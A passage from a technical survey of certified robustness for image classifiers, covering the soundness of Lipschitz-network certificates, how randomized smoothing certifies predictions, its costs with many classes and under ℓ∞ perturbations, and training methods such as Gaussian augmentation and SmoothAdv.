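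Small differences in the table deserve some caution. In 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues reported a 49-million-parameter LiResNet with 55.2% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy at 36/255, while the later version in the table has 53.0% and 40.2%. Changing the size and training recipe moved both figures by about two points, more than the gap between LiResNet and BRONet at any radius.

### Whether the certificates are sound

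The certified radius is valid only if $L$ is at least the true Lipschitz constant. GloRo and LiResNet estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W^\top W$ to turn it towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which $W$ stretches the current vector. This factor cannot exceed the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, and stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

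For example, let $W$ stretch one direction by 2.0 and another by 1.9. Starting halfway between them, power iteration estimates the larger stretch as 1.974 after five steps, which is 1.3% too low. If ten layers all had this error, the certified radius would be about 14% too large. More steps reduce the error, and using an upper bound instead keeps it from inflating the radius. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which repeatedly squares $W^\top W$ and takes a norm that can only overestimate. In this example, it gives 2.32, then 2.13, then 2.05.

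Software errors can do much more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in GloRo's reference code, one of which affected networks with very small weights. Tobler et al. repeatedly halved the weights of an ordinary MNIST network's second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Eventually the code computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small.

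This caused the code to report the false 98.42% certified accuracy mentioned earlier, at $\ell_2$ radius 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found 8,682 that the code had certified but that had adversarial examples within that radius. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

The second flaw was that the code certified any input whose output scores were all equal, at any radius, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third flaw was a rounding error that made the computed Lipschitz constant zero when weights were tiny.

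They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and a slower method that never underestimates the spectral norm. The proof covers networks made of dense layers with ReLU, whereas the leading CIFAR-100 networks use convolutions or shifts and other activations. The proof also describes an idealised network, so some rounding problems remain when the real network runs on ordinary hardware.

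The concern with LipNeXt is how accurately training preserves orthogonality. Its updates use a truncated series for each rotation, which introduces small errors, and training restores exact orthogonality only once per epoch. It also runs in 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

A small error in the Lipschitz constant would barely change published accuracies. Interpolating between LiResNet's results at radii 36/255 and 72/255 suggests that underestimating the constant by 1% would overstate the network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 by about 0.1 percentage points.

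## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction, and what many classes cost it

A Lipschitz network's certificate depends on a limit that its designers build into every layer. Randomized smoothing gives a similar certificate for any base classifier, whatever its layers, by taking a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Each certificate requires thousands of runs of the network, and on datasets with many classes the vote is often too divided to certify anything.

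### From a vote to a radius

Let $f$ be the base classifier, which returns one class for each image. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every colour value:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Write $p_A$ for the probability of the most frequent class and $p_B$ for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label of $g$ stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

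$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. It is 0 for $p=0.5$, 1 for $p=0.841$ and 2 for $p=0.977$, and negative for $p$ below 0.5.

The formula for $R$ follows from a bound on how fast each class's score can change. The score of class $c$ is $s_c(x)=\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{P}(f(x+\varepsilon)=c)\big)$, which is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz for any base classifier $f$. A perturbation $\delta$ can therefore lower the top class's score by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raise any other class's score by at most the same amount. The gap between them shrinks by at most $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, so it stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_2<R$. This certificate has the same form as the one for Lipschitz networks, $M/(L\sqrt2)$, with $1/\sigma$ in place of $L$ and 2 in place of $\sqrt2$.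 The factor is 2 because the bound applies to each score separately rather than to the whole vector of scores.

The $1/\sigma$ comes from how quickly $p_A$ can fall as the noise moves. Moving the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes how much of it lands in the region of images that $f$ labels A. The ratio between the old and new noise densities depends only on the position along the direction of $\delta$, so for a given $p_A$, the region that loses the most probability is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. If $p_A$ is 0.977, this boundary is $2\sigma$ away from $x$. Moving $\sigma$ towards it lowers the probability to 0.841, and moving $2\sigma$ lowers it to 0.5. In this worst case, each step of length $\sigma$ towards the boundary lowers the score by exactly 1.

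This argument doesn't use the network's weights, which is a great advantage for ordinary architectures. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the Lipschitz constants of all the layers of a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.25. The product was about $3\times10^{12}$, so a radius certified from it would be practically zero. Smoothing can certify radii of up to 0.95 with such a network.

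However, the certificate has to hold for even the worst base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the radius can't be increased without more information about the classifier, because for every longer perturbation there is some base classifier with these probabilities whose smoothed label changes. For two classes, this worst-case classifier is linear. Neural networks usually aren't linear, so their smoothed versions are probably more robust than the certificate guarantees. Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius for base classifiers whose output changes slowly around the image. But they can only estimate how slowly it changes, using a search much like a PGD attack, so they present the larger radii as approximations rather than guarantees.

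### Estimating the vote by sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate $p_A$ in four steps:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the network and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run $n=100{,}000$ new noisy copies and count the candidate's votes, $k$.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound $\underline{p_A}$, the value of $p_A$ at which $k$ or more votes would occur with probability only $\alpha=0.001$.
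4. Abstain if $\underline{p_A}$ is at most one half. Otherwise, return the candidate with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

The last step sets $p_B=1-\underline{p_A}$ instead of estimating $p_B$. This is the worst case, in which all the other votes go to a single class. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the formula for $R$ reduces to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

The second step needs new copies because the class that wins a small vote often wins partly by chance, and reusing those votes would overstate its probability. If the first step picks the wrong class, the procedure nearly always abstains, which lowers certified accuracy but doesn't produce false certificates.

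Estimating the candidate class's probability from 100,000 noisy copies reduces the certified radius only slightly. If the classifier assigns 99,000 of them to that class, the lower bound on the probability is 0.9890 and the radius is $2.29\sigma$, compared with $2.33\sigma$ if the probability were known to be exactly 0.99. With 990 out of 1,000 copies, the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to $1.98\sigma$.

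Even if all $n$ copies agree, the certified radius is limited. The lower bound is then $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius is at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table gives this maximum for $\alpha=0.001$.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p_A$ after a unanimous vote | Largest radius | Largest radius at $\sigma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ | 0.62 |
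| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\sigma$ | 1.09 |

The ceiling applies even to a classifier that predicts the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite. The ceiling explains why published curves of smoothed accuracy fall gradually and then drop straight to zero. That drop comes from the number of samples, so it can't be used to judge the network.

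The sampling is also slow. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduces the time by using confidence sequences, which let the sampling stop as soon as the votes settle whether an image is robust at a chosen radius. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), this method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for the standard method, and its certified accuracy was within 0.6 points of the standard method's at every radius.

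Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation, because the most frequent class only has to be clearly ahead of the second. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates without leaving the certified radius, because the vote may be almost tied near the edge. A small sample is then often not enough to determine which class is ahead, although the ideal smoothed classifier still gives the right answer.

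### How much noise to add

The radius is proportional to $\sigma$, so with more noise a smaller majority is enough. To certify radius $r$, the procedure needs a lower bound of $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ on $p_A$:

| Radius | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| 1.0 | above the ceiling | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 2.0 | above the ceiling | above the ceiling | 0.977 |

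But noise also makes the image harder to recognise. At $\sigma=0.25$, it typically shifts each colour value by about 64 of the 255 steps. Over a whole CIFAR image, the noise has an $\ell_2$ length of about $0.25\times55.4\approx13.9$, more than fourteen times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify.

How much this matters depends on how different the classes look. Suppose two images of different classes are an $\ell_2$ distance $D$ apart. The best possible base classifier can tell noisy copies of them apart with probability $\Phi(D/2\sigma)$. For $D=1$, that is 0.977 at $\sigma=0.25$, 0.841 at 0.5 and 0.691 at 1.0, which are the probabilities needed for radius 0.5 in the table. In this ideal case, the certified radius is $D/2$ at every noise level, which is also the largest radius that the distance between the images allows.

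A ship and a horse differ in overall shape and in most of the background, so $D$ is large and the vote stays clear even under heavy noise. A maple and an oak may differ mainly in leaf texture. If $D$ is only 0.25, the best classifier is right 69% of the time at $\sigma=0.25$ and 55% of the time at $\sigma=1.0$. Its certified radius would still be 0.125 in theory, but a real network must learn this faint pattern from 500 training images per class, and if its accuracy falls slightly below 55%, the smoothed classifier may abstain.

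Real networks therefore face a trade-off. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) measured it on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a large pretrained classifier that first removes some of the noise from each copy. The first three rows below show this classifier's certified accuracy at a fixed noise level. The last two show the results of their own method, which chooses the noise level for each image.

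| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 73.90% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 62.23% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 39.85% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |
| Chosen per image | 68.34% | 55.25% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 19.85% | 7.62% | 3.54% |
| Chosen per image, classifier fine-tuned | 70.53% | 57.48% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 24.68% | 12.46% | 6.65% |

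No single noise level gives high certified accuracy at both small and large radii. Certified accuracy falls to zero at the expected maximum radius of $3.20\sigma$, which is 0.80 for the lowest noise level and 1.60 for the middle one.

Choosing the noise level separately for each image can invalidate the certificate. The theorem compares votes taken under the same noise, so it no longer applies if a small perturbation could also change $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues prove that it is enough for $\sigma$ to stay constant within the certified ball. They train a second network to predict the best noise level, smooth that network too, and use its certificate to show that its choice doesn't change within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their failure probabilities add up. This takes 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for a fixed noise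 level.

The result is a single classifier that certifies some images at every radius, but with a considerable loss of certified accuracy. Without fine-tuning, it does worse than a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5. With fine-tuning, it does better than the best fixed noise level only at radii of 1.5 and above, even though the fixed-noise classifiers were not fine-tuned. Sun and colleagues report a more favourable comparison with an earlier method that also varies the noise. Their method certifies 45.27% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.15% for the earlier one.

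A fixed noise level is therefore still the better choice when only one radius matters. At the usual $\ell_2$ radii of up to 108/255 (0.42), the lowest of the three noise levels works best on CIFAR-10, so adapting the noise would probably gain little.

### Why a divided vote is hard to certify

The assumption that all the other votes go to one rival is exact for two classes but can be very wrong for a hundred. Suppose that an image gets 45% of the votes for "maple", 10% for "oak" and the remaining 45% spread over other classes, none of them above 10%. At $\sigma=0.25$, the full formula gives

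$$R=\frac{0.25}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.45)-\Phi^{-1}(0.10)\Big)=0.125\times(-0.126+1.282)\approx0.144.$$

"Maple" gets 0.45 of the votes, more than four times the share of any other class, and the prediction is provably stable at radius 36/255 (0.141). The usual procedure abstains from certifying it because 0.45 is below one half, and more samples won't change that. Its prediction step compares only the top two classes and would need just 100 noisy copies to return "maple".

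An idealised example shows how the problem grows with the number of classes. Suppose that each class has one typical image, that all these images are at $\ell_2$ distance 1 from each other, and that the base classifier assigns each noisy copy to the nearest one. By symmetry, the smoothed classifier does the same, so the true boundary distance of every typical image is 0.5, however many classes there are. The certified radii, calculated with exact probabilities, are smaller:

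| Classes | $\sigma$ | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Radius with $p_B=1-p_A$ | Radius with the true $p_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.023 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.014 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.620 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.058 | abstains | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.009 | abstains | 0.35 |

Each additional class takes a few votes from the correct one. At $\sigma=0.25$, going from 2 to 100 classes shrinks the certified radius by about a quarter with the true $p_B$, and by five sixths under the usual assumption that all wrong votes go to a single class. The loss on CIFAR-100 should be smaller, because a maple image probably loses most of its votes to a few other tree classes. The assumption lowers the radius least when the wrong votes are concentrated in one class.

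The usual assumption also does little harm when the vote is nearly unanimous. If the right class has 95% of the votes and the runner-up has 4%, it gives a certified radius of $1.64\sigma$, compared with $1.70\sigma$ from the full formula. For 60% and 10%, the radii are $0.25\sigma$ and $0.77\sigma$. The loss therefore falls mainly on images that are hard for the network to classify, and it lowers certified accuracy most at small radii.

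The simplest remedy is to reduce the noise. In the 100-class example, lowering $\sigma$ to 0.10 makes the vote almost unanimous, and the usual assumption then gives a radius of about 0.40. The smoothing baseline in *RRISE* (2026) likewise uses $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10 but $\sigma = 0.10$ on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

But less noise also lowers the largest radius that can be certified. At $\sigma=0.10$, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.38, so every image would fail at 108/255, no matter how good the network is. Reaching that radius would take about 600,000 copies per image. If a smoothed classifier has zero certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-100, the only reason may therefore be that the noise level was low.

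### Tighter bounds for many classes

The full formula requires an upper bound on $p_B$, but the runner-up class isn't known in advance. The Bonferroni correction is to compute a bound for each of the $K$ classes with a failure probability of $\alpha/K$, so that the chance that any bound fails is at most $\alpha$.

This makes every individual bound a little looser. With 100,000 copies and 100 classes, the radius in the maple example falls from 0.144 to about 0.140, just too small to certify the prediction at 36/255. When the vote is unanimous and there are 10,000 copies, the correction lowers the maximum radius from the usual procedure's $3.20\sigma$ to $3.05\sigma$ for 100 classes and $2.99\sigma$ for 1,000. The full formula therefore gives much larger radii than the usual procedure when votes are divided, but slightly smaller ones when they are clear.

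Delattre and colleagues group classes so that they can divide $\alpha$ by a smaller number. They use the first 100 copies to sort the classes into three groups: the winner, the runner-up and everything else. As long as the third group has more votes than the runner-up, they move the class with the most votes out of it and into a group of its own. They then use new copies to bound the probability of each group, and take the highest bound among the winner's rivals as $p_B$. This is valid because a group is at least as probable as any class in it. They usually end up with three to five groups, so on ImageNet they divide $\alpha$ by at most five instead of by 1,000.

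This works better when the votes are spread over fewer classes. In the maple example, if the remaining 45% go to five classes with 9% each, four of them must be separated from the merged group, giving seven groups in total. If the same votes are spread over 45 classes with 1% each, about 35 must be separated, and most of the advantage disappears.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 10,000 copies, the grouped bound stayed close to the better of the two simpler methods and sometimes beat both. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, which Delattre and colleagues attribute to its larger number of classes. They didn't test CIFAR-100. Its 100 classes suggest a gain between those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the low noise levels people use there make votes less divided, which leaves less to gain.

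Delattre and colleagues also criticise earlier work, including Voráček's, for dividing $\alpha$ by only two, as if the top two classes had been fixed in advance. They give a counterexample in which this raises the true failure rate above $\alpha$. The objection applies only to bounds that use $p_B$. Voráček's other improvement, a randomized version of the Clopper-Pearson bound that gives strictly stronger certificates, also works with the usual procedure.

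*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) estimates the top class's lead over the second directly instead of bounding each probability separately. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points at the four smallest radii reported. At the largest radii, from 3.0 to 4.5, the reported accuracy is 53.8% throughout, while the standard bound certifies nothing. The 53.8% figure is hard to believe. Accuracy under the standard bound probably drops to zero because the sample is small, and a small sample can't support radii far beyond that point. The method also replaces $\Phi^{-1}$ with a Taylor approximation, which may have caused the error.

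### Replacing the votes with a formula

The highest recent figures come from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, which runs the unmodified image through the network once and approximates the network near that image with a linear function. A linear function has Gaussian outputs under Gaussian noise, so a formula gives the distribution of the class scores. The method then replaces this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. The share of samples in which the top class has the highest probability replaces the vote, and a Clopper-Pearson bound on this share gives the radius.

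The Clopper-Pearson bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the scores vary little, but their bound on the difference contains an unspecified constant, and they never subtract this bound from $p_A$. Their bound also doesn't include the error from treating the network as linear. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR image has a length of almost 28, so a linear approximation around the original image is unlikely to be accurate.

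Their own results suggest that this error is very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, they report these certified accuracies at $\sigma=0.5$:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling of the network | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

Both methods use 100,000 samples, enough for direct sampling to measure $p_A$ to within about half a percentage point, and certify an image at radius 0 only if the lower bound on $p_A$ is above one half. If both rows describe the same network, as the set-up implies, then for at least 77% of the test images the new method puts $p_A$ above one half when its true value is below or barely above one half. Some of those predictions may still be stable, because a class can win with less than half of the votes, but the claimed bound on $p_A$ is wrong. The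 85.4% and 75.2% are therefore estimates and shouldn't be listed as certified accuracies.

### The barrier for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations

For an image with $d$ colour values, a smoothing certificate of $\ell_2$ radius $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. A particular network may be safe in a larger box, but proving this requires more information about the network than $p_A$ and $p_B$. The corners of any larger box lie outside the $\ell_2$ ball, and Cohen and colleagues proved that for each point outside the ball, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ has a different smoothed prediction there.

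For CIFAR images, certifying an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the noise level must be at least 0.46. If 90% of the votes go to the right class, it must be 1.36, so the typical noise in each colour value would be larger than the range from black to full brightness. For ImageNet images of 224×224 pixels, the required $\ell_2$ radius is 12.2, and the noise level must be at least 3.2 even if every vote agrees.

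Larger images tolerate more noise. When an image is enlarged from 56 to 224 pixels a side, each original pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging over the block reduces the noise by a factor of four. The base classifier can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, and the $\ell_2$ radius grows fourfold. But $\sqrt d$ also grows fourfold, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same.

The barrier also applies to other kinds of noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that if a noise distribution guarantees a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius for every base classifier, the noise in nearly all colour values must grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so both need the same amount of noise for a given $\ell_\infty$ radius, but the vote under that noise is much more likely to be divided with 100 classes.

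## How the classifier under the noise is trained

Adversarial training sets a network's weights and randomized smoothing certifies its predictions, so the two can work together. For example, Blum and colleagues trained a base classifier with TRADES, an adversarial training method, modified to add Gaussian noise to every image. The smoothed classifier has 62.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255, while an adversarially trained network without smoothing has roughly zero certified accuracy at that radius.

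The usual smoothing certificate depends on the base classifier only through $p_A$, the probability of the most frequent class under the noise. At a given noise level, training can therefore raise certified accuracy only by making the network classify more noisy copies of the inputs correctly.

### Gaussian noise augmentation

A network trained only on clean images labels very few noisy copies correctly. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 10.9% with noise of $\sigma=0.25$, barely above chance. After smoothing with $\sigma=0.5$, its certified accuracy was 10.49% at radius 0 and 2.04% at radius 0.5. The network probably gives nearly every noisy image the same label, because random guesses would hardly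 ever give the right class a majority.

Cohen and colleagues solved this by training on noisy images. For each training image, the network sees $m$ copies with fresh noise $\delta_i$, usually at the noise level planned for certification, and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_i),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In the tests by Nandy and colleagues, a network trained this way at $\sigma=0.5$ had a certified accuracy of 62.13% at radius 0 and 40.38% at radius 0.5.

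The number of noisy copies of each image used in training seems to matter a good deal. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) lists a Gaussian-trained network with 42.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and $\sigma=0.25$. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.0% with four copies. Other training details may explain part of the gap, but any new method will show a much larger improvement if it is compared with the first network instead of the second.

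This loss also gives training little to learn from once errors on noisy copies become rare, and using more copies can't fully solve this. Suppose the network already labels 99.9% of an image's noisy copies correctly. Training for 150 epochs with four copies per epoch uses 600 copies of that image, and there is a 55% chance that the network labels all of them correctly. The largest certified radii depend on removing the remaining rare errors, which an attack can find deliberately.

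### Attacking the averaged prediction

SmoothAdv, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attacks the smoothed classifier during training instead of the base classifier. A vote is a count, so it has no useful gradient. SmoothAdv therefore replaces each vote with $F_y$, the probability that the base classifier gives the true class, and uses PGD to find the image within $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ that makes the average probability as low as possible:

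$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\;-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+\delta_i)\Big).$$

The network then trains on $\hat x+\delta_1,\dots,\hat x+\delta_m$, with the same noise samples that the attack used.

SmoothAdv averages the true class's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm, and this order affects which perturbation the attack selects. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies. One perturbation leaves the true class with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, and another leaves it with 0.40 and 0.40. An attack on the average loss selects the first perturbation, because its average loss is 2.36, compared with 0.92 for the second. But the true class still wins one of the two votes after the first perturbation and neither after the second. SmoothAdv selects the second, because it lowers the average probability to 0.40 instead of 0.455. Cohen and colleagues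 had tried attacking the average loss and found it ineffective.

With one noisy copy, the two objectives are identical. Salman and colleagues used one copy when training on ImageNet and still raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%, so part of the benefit must come from training on noisy adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, using more copies in the attack tended to raise certified accuracy.

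The 2019 results on CIFAR-10 were a large step forward. The table gives certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ radii.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with ImageNet pretraining and unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

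No single network produced all the results in a row, because Salman and colleagues chose the best network for each radius from a grid of up to 640 combinations of settings. Choosing on the test set inflates the results slightly, but by far less than the 11 to 16 points between the first two rows. The weak baseline is a bigger concern, since the Gaussian-trained networks of Sun and colleagues reach 50.0% at radius 0.5, which removes about half of SmoothAdv's lead there. At radius 1.0 they reach only 23.8%, so most of the lead at large radii remains.

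Salman and colleagues also attacked Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, whose accuracy under attack was lower than SmoothAdv's certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack can only overestimate robustness, and certified accuracy almost never does, so SmoothAdv's classifiers must be more robust, not just easier to certify.

Blum and colleagues kept this set-up but replaced the PGD loss with TRADES. With $\eta$ for the noise, their loss is

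$$L\big(f(x+\eta),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\eta),\,f(x'+\eta)\big).$$

The penalty compares the outputs for the original and perturbed images under the same noise, so it measures only the effect of the perturbation. Training uses $\beta=6$, $\sigma=0.12$ and $\epsilon=0.435$, the $\ell_2$ radius needed to cover $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 2/255. At this low noise level, 100,000 noisy copies of an image can certify a radius of at most 0.457. An image therefore counts towards the 62.6% only if the network mislabels at most three of its copies.

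This result is close to those of certified training methods designed directly for $\ell_\infty$. AD-CERT, for example, has 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy at the same radius, compared with 62.6% and 78.8% here, although the architectures differ.

Salman and colleagues report an even higher certified accuracy of 68.2% at 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy. They chose this network from all those they had trained, including the ones that used extra data. Zhang and Sun calculated that no classifier could exceed 67.49% at this radius. The 68.2% result is above that limit by an amount within sampling error, but it adds to the reasons to doubt that the limit is so low.

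### Putting adversarially trained networks under noise

Smoothing can also certify a network that was trained adversarially without any noise. This helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the certificate, because the certification procedure stays the same while the training changes. With $\sigma=0.5$, Nandy and colleagues found the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training of the base classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
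|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.49% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 13.82% | 10.48% | 7.69% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 30.37% | 23.98% | 18.40% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.13% | 40.38% | 20.81% |
| SmoothAdv | 57.59% | 47.67% | 37.55% |

Adversarial training without noise helps, but for most images, the right class still doesn't get a majority of the predictions under noise. Salman and colleagues likewise found that SmoothAdv gave noticeably higher certified accuracy than smoothing an adversarially trained network at every radius.

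Nandy and colleagues traced much of the failure to batch normalisation, which at test time uses a mean and variance stored during training. Noise changes both, so the stored statistics no longer fit. They added noise to a batch of other images and ran it through the network to compute new statistics, without changing any weights. The table shows accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images before and after this correction.

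| Training | No noise | $\sigma=0.25$, before → after | $\sigma=0.5$, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 10.9% → 40.1% | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 82.1% | 40.2% → 74.2% | 16.1% → 62.4% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ radius 1 | 81.6% | 47.5% → 75.8% | 21.5% → 64.9% |

The adversarially trained networks recover most of their accuracy, while the ordinary network's accuracy stays low. Adversarial training therefore seems to teach a network features that survive random noise, even though the network never trains on such noise. With the corrected statistics and a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5, both adversarially trained networks certified more CIFAR-10 images than the Gaussian-trained one, and networks trained on $\ell_2$ attacks did about as well as SmoothAdv.

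The near-zero results from branch-and-bound verifiers are harder to read as a sign that adversarially trained networks are fragile, because networks of the same general kind, though with a different architecture, have substantial certified accuracy under randomized smoothing. Nandy and colleagues also found that networks that overfitted during adversarial training did worse both under attack and under smoothing, as we would expect if the two kinds of robustness have a common source.

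Two of their claims go too far. Their highest figures, such as 53.64% at radius 0.5 and 42.76% at radius 1.0, come from a procedure called Auto-Noise, which chooses $\sigma$ separately for each test image. They don't prove that this choice is stable under attack, so these figures aren't certified accuracies.

The paper also proposes taking the prediction from the original network and the certificate from the smoothed one, to preserve clean accuracy. But the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier's vote, so an attacker may be able to change the original network's answer without changing that vote.

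### What later training losses reward

Several later methods add other terms to Gaussian training:

- MACER rewards a larger certified radius, using a smooth approximation that training can differentiate. It doesn't need an attack.
- Consistency regularisation penalises differences between the network's predictions on noisy copies of the same image. Like the TRADES penalty, it looks at how much the output moves and leaves correctness to the ordinary loss.
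- SmoothMix combines an adversarial search with mixup, a technique that trains on blends of images and their labels. It aims to make the smoothed classifier's confidence more accurate.
- CAT-RS, by Jeong and colleagues, treats images differently depending on how well the network already handles them.

Jeong and colleagues argue that some noisy copies are too corrupted to be worth learning, and that forcing the network to fit them can make it worse on other images. For each training image, CAT-RS draws $M=4$ noisy copies and measures the share $\hat p$ that the network labels correctly. It then draws $K$ from the binomial distribution with $M$ trials and success probability $\hat p$, and trains only on the $K$ copies with the lowest loss, or on the single lowest-loss copy if $K=0$. If the network labels two of the four copies correctly, it trains on about two of the four on average.

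When $K=M$, a second term comes in:

$$L_{\text{CAT-RS}}=L_{\text{low}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[K=M]\,L_{\text{high}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{low}}$ is the loss on the selected copies. For $L_{\text{high}}$, an attack shifts each noise vector slightly to make the prediction worse, and the loss uses the worst of the four results. SmoothAdv shifts the image instead of the noise. The target for $L_{\text{high}}$ is the class probabilities from a smoothed classifier trained earlier with Gaussian noise. Using these probabilities instead of the label keeps the term from pushing confidence up without limit.

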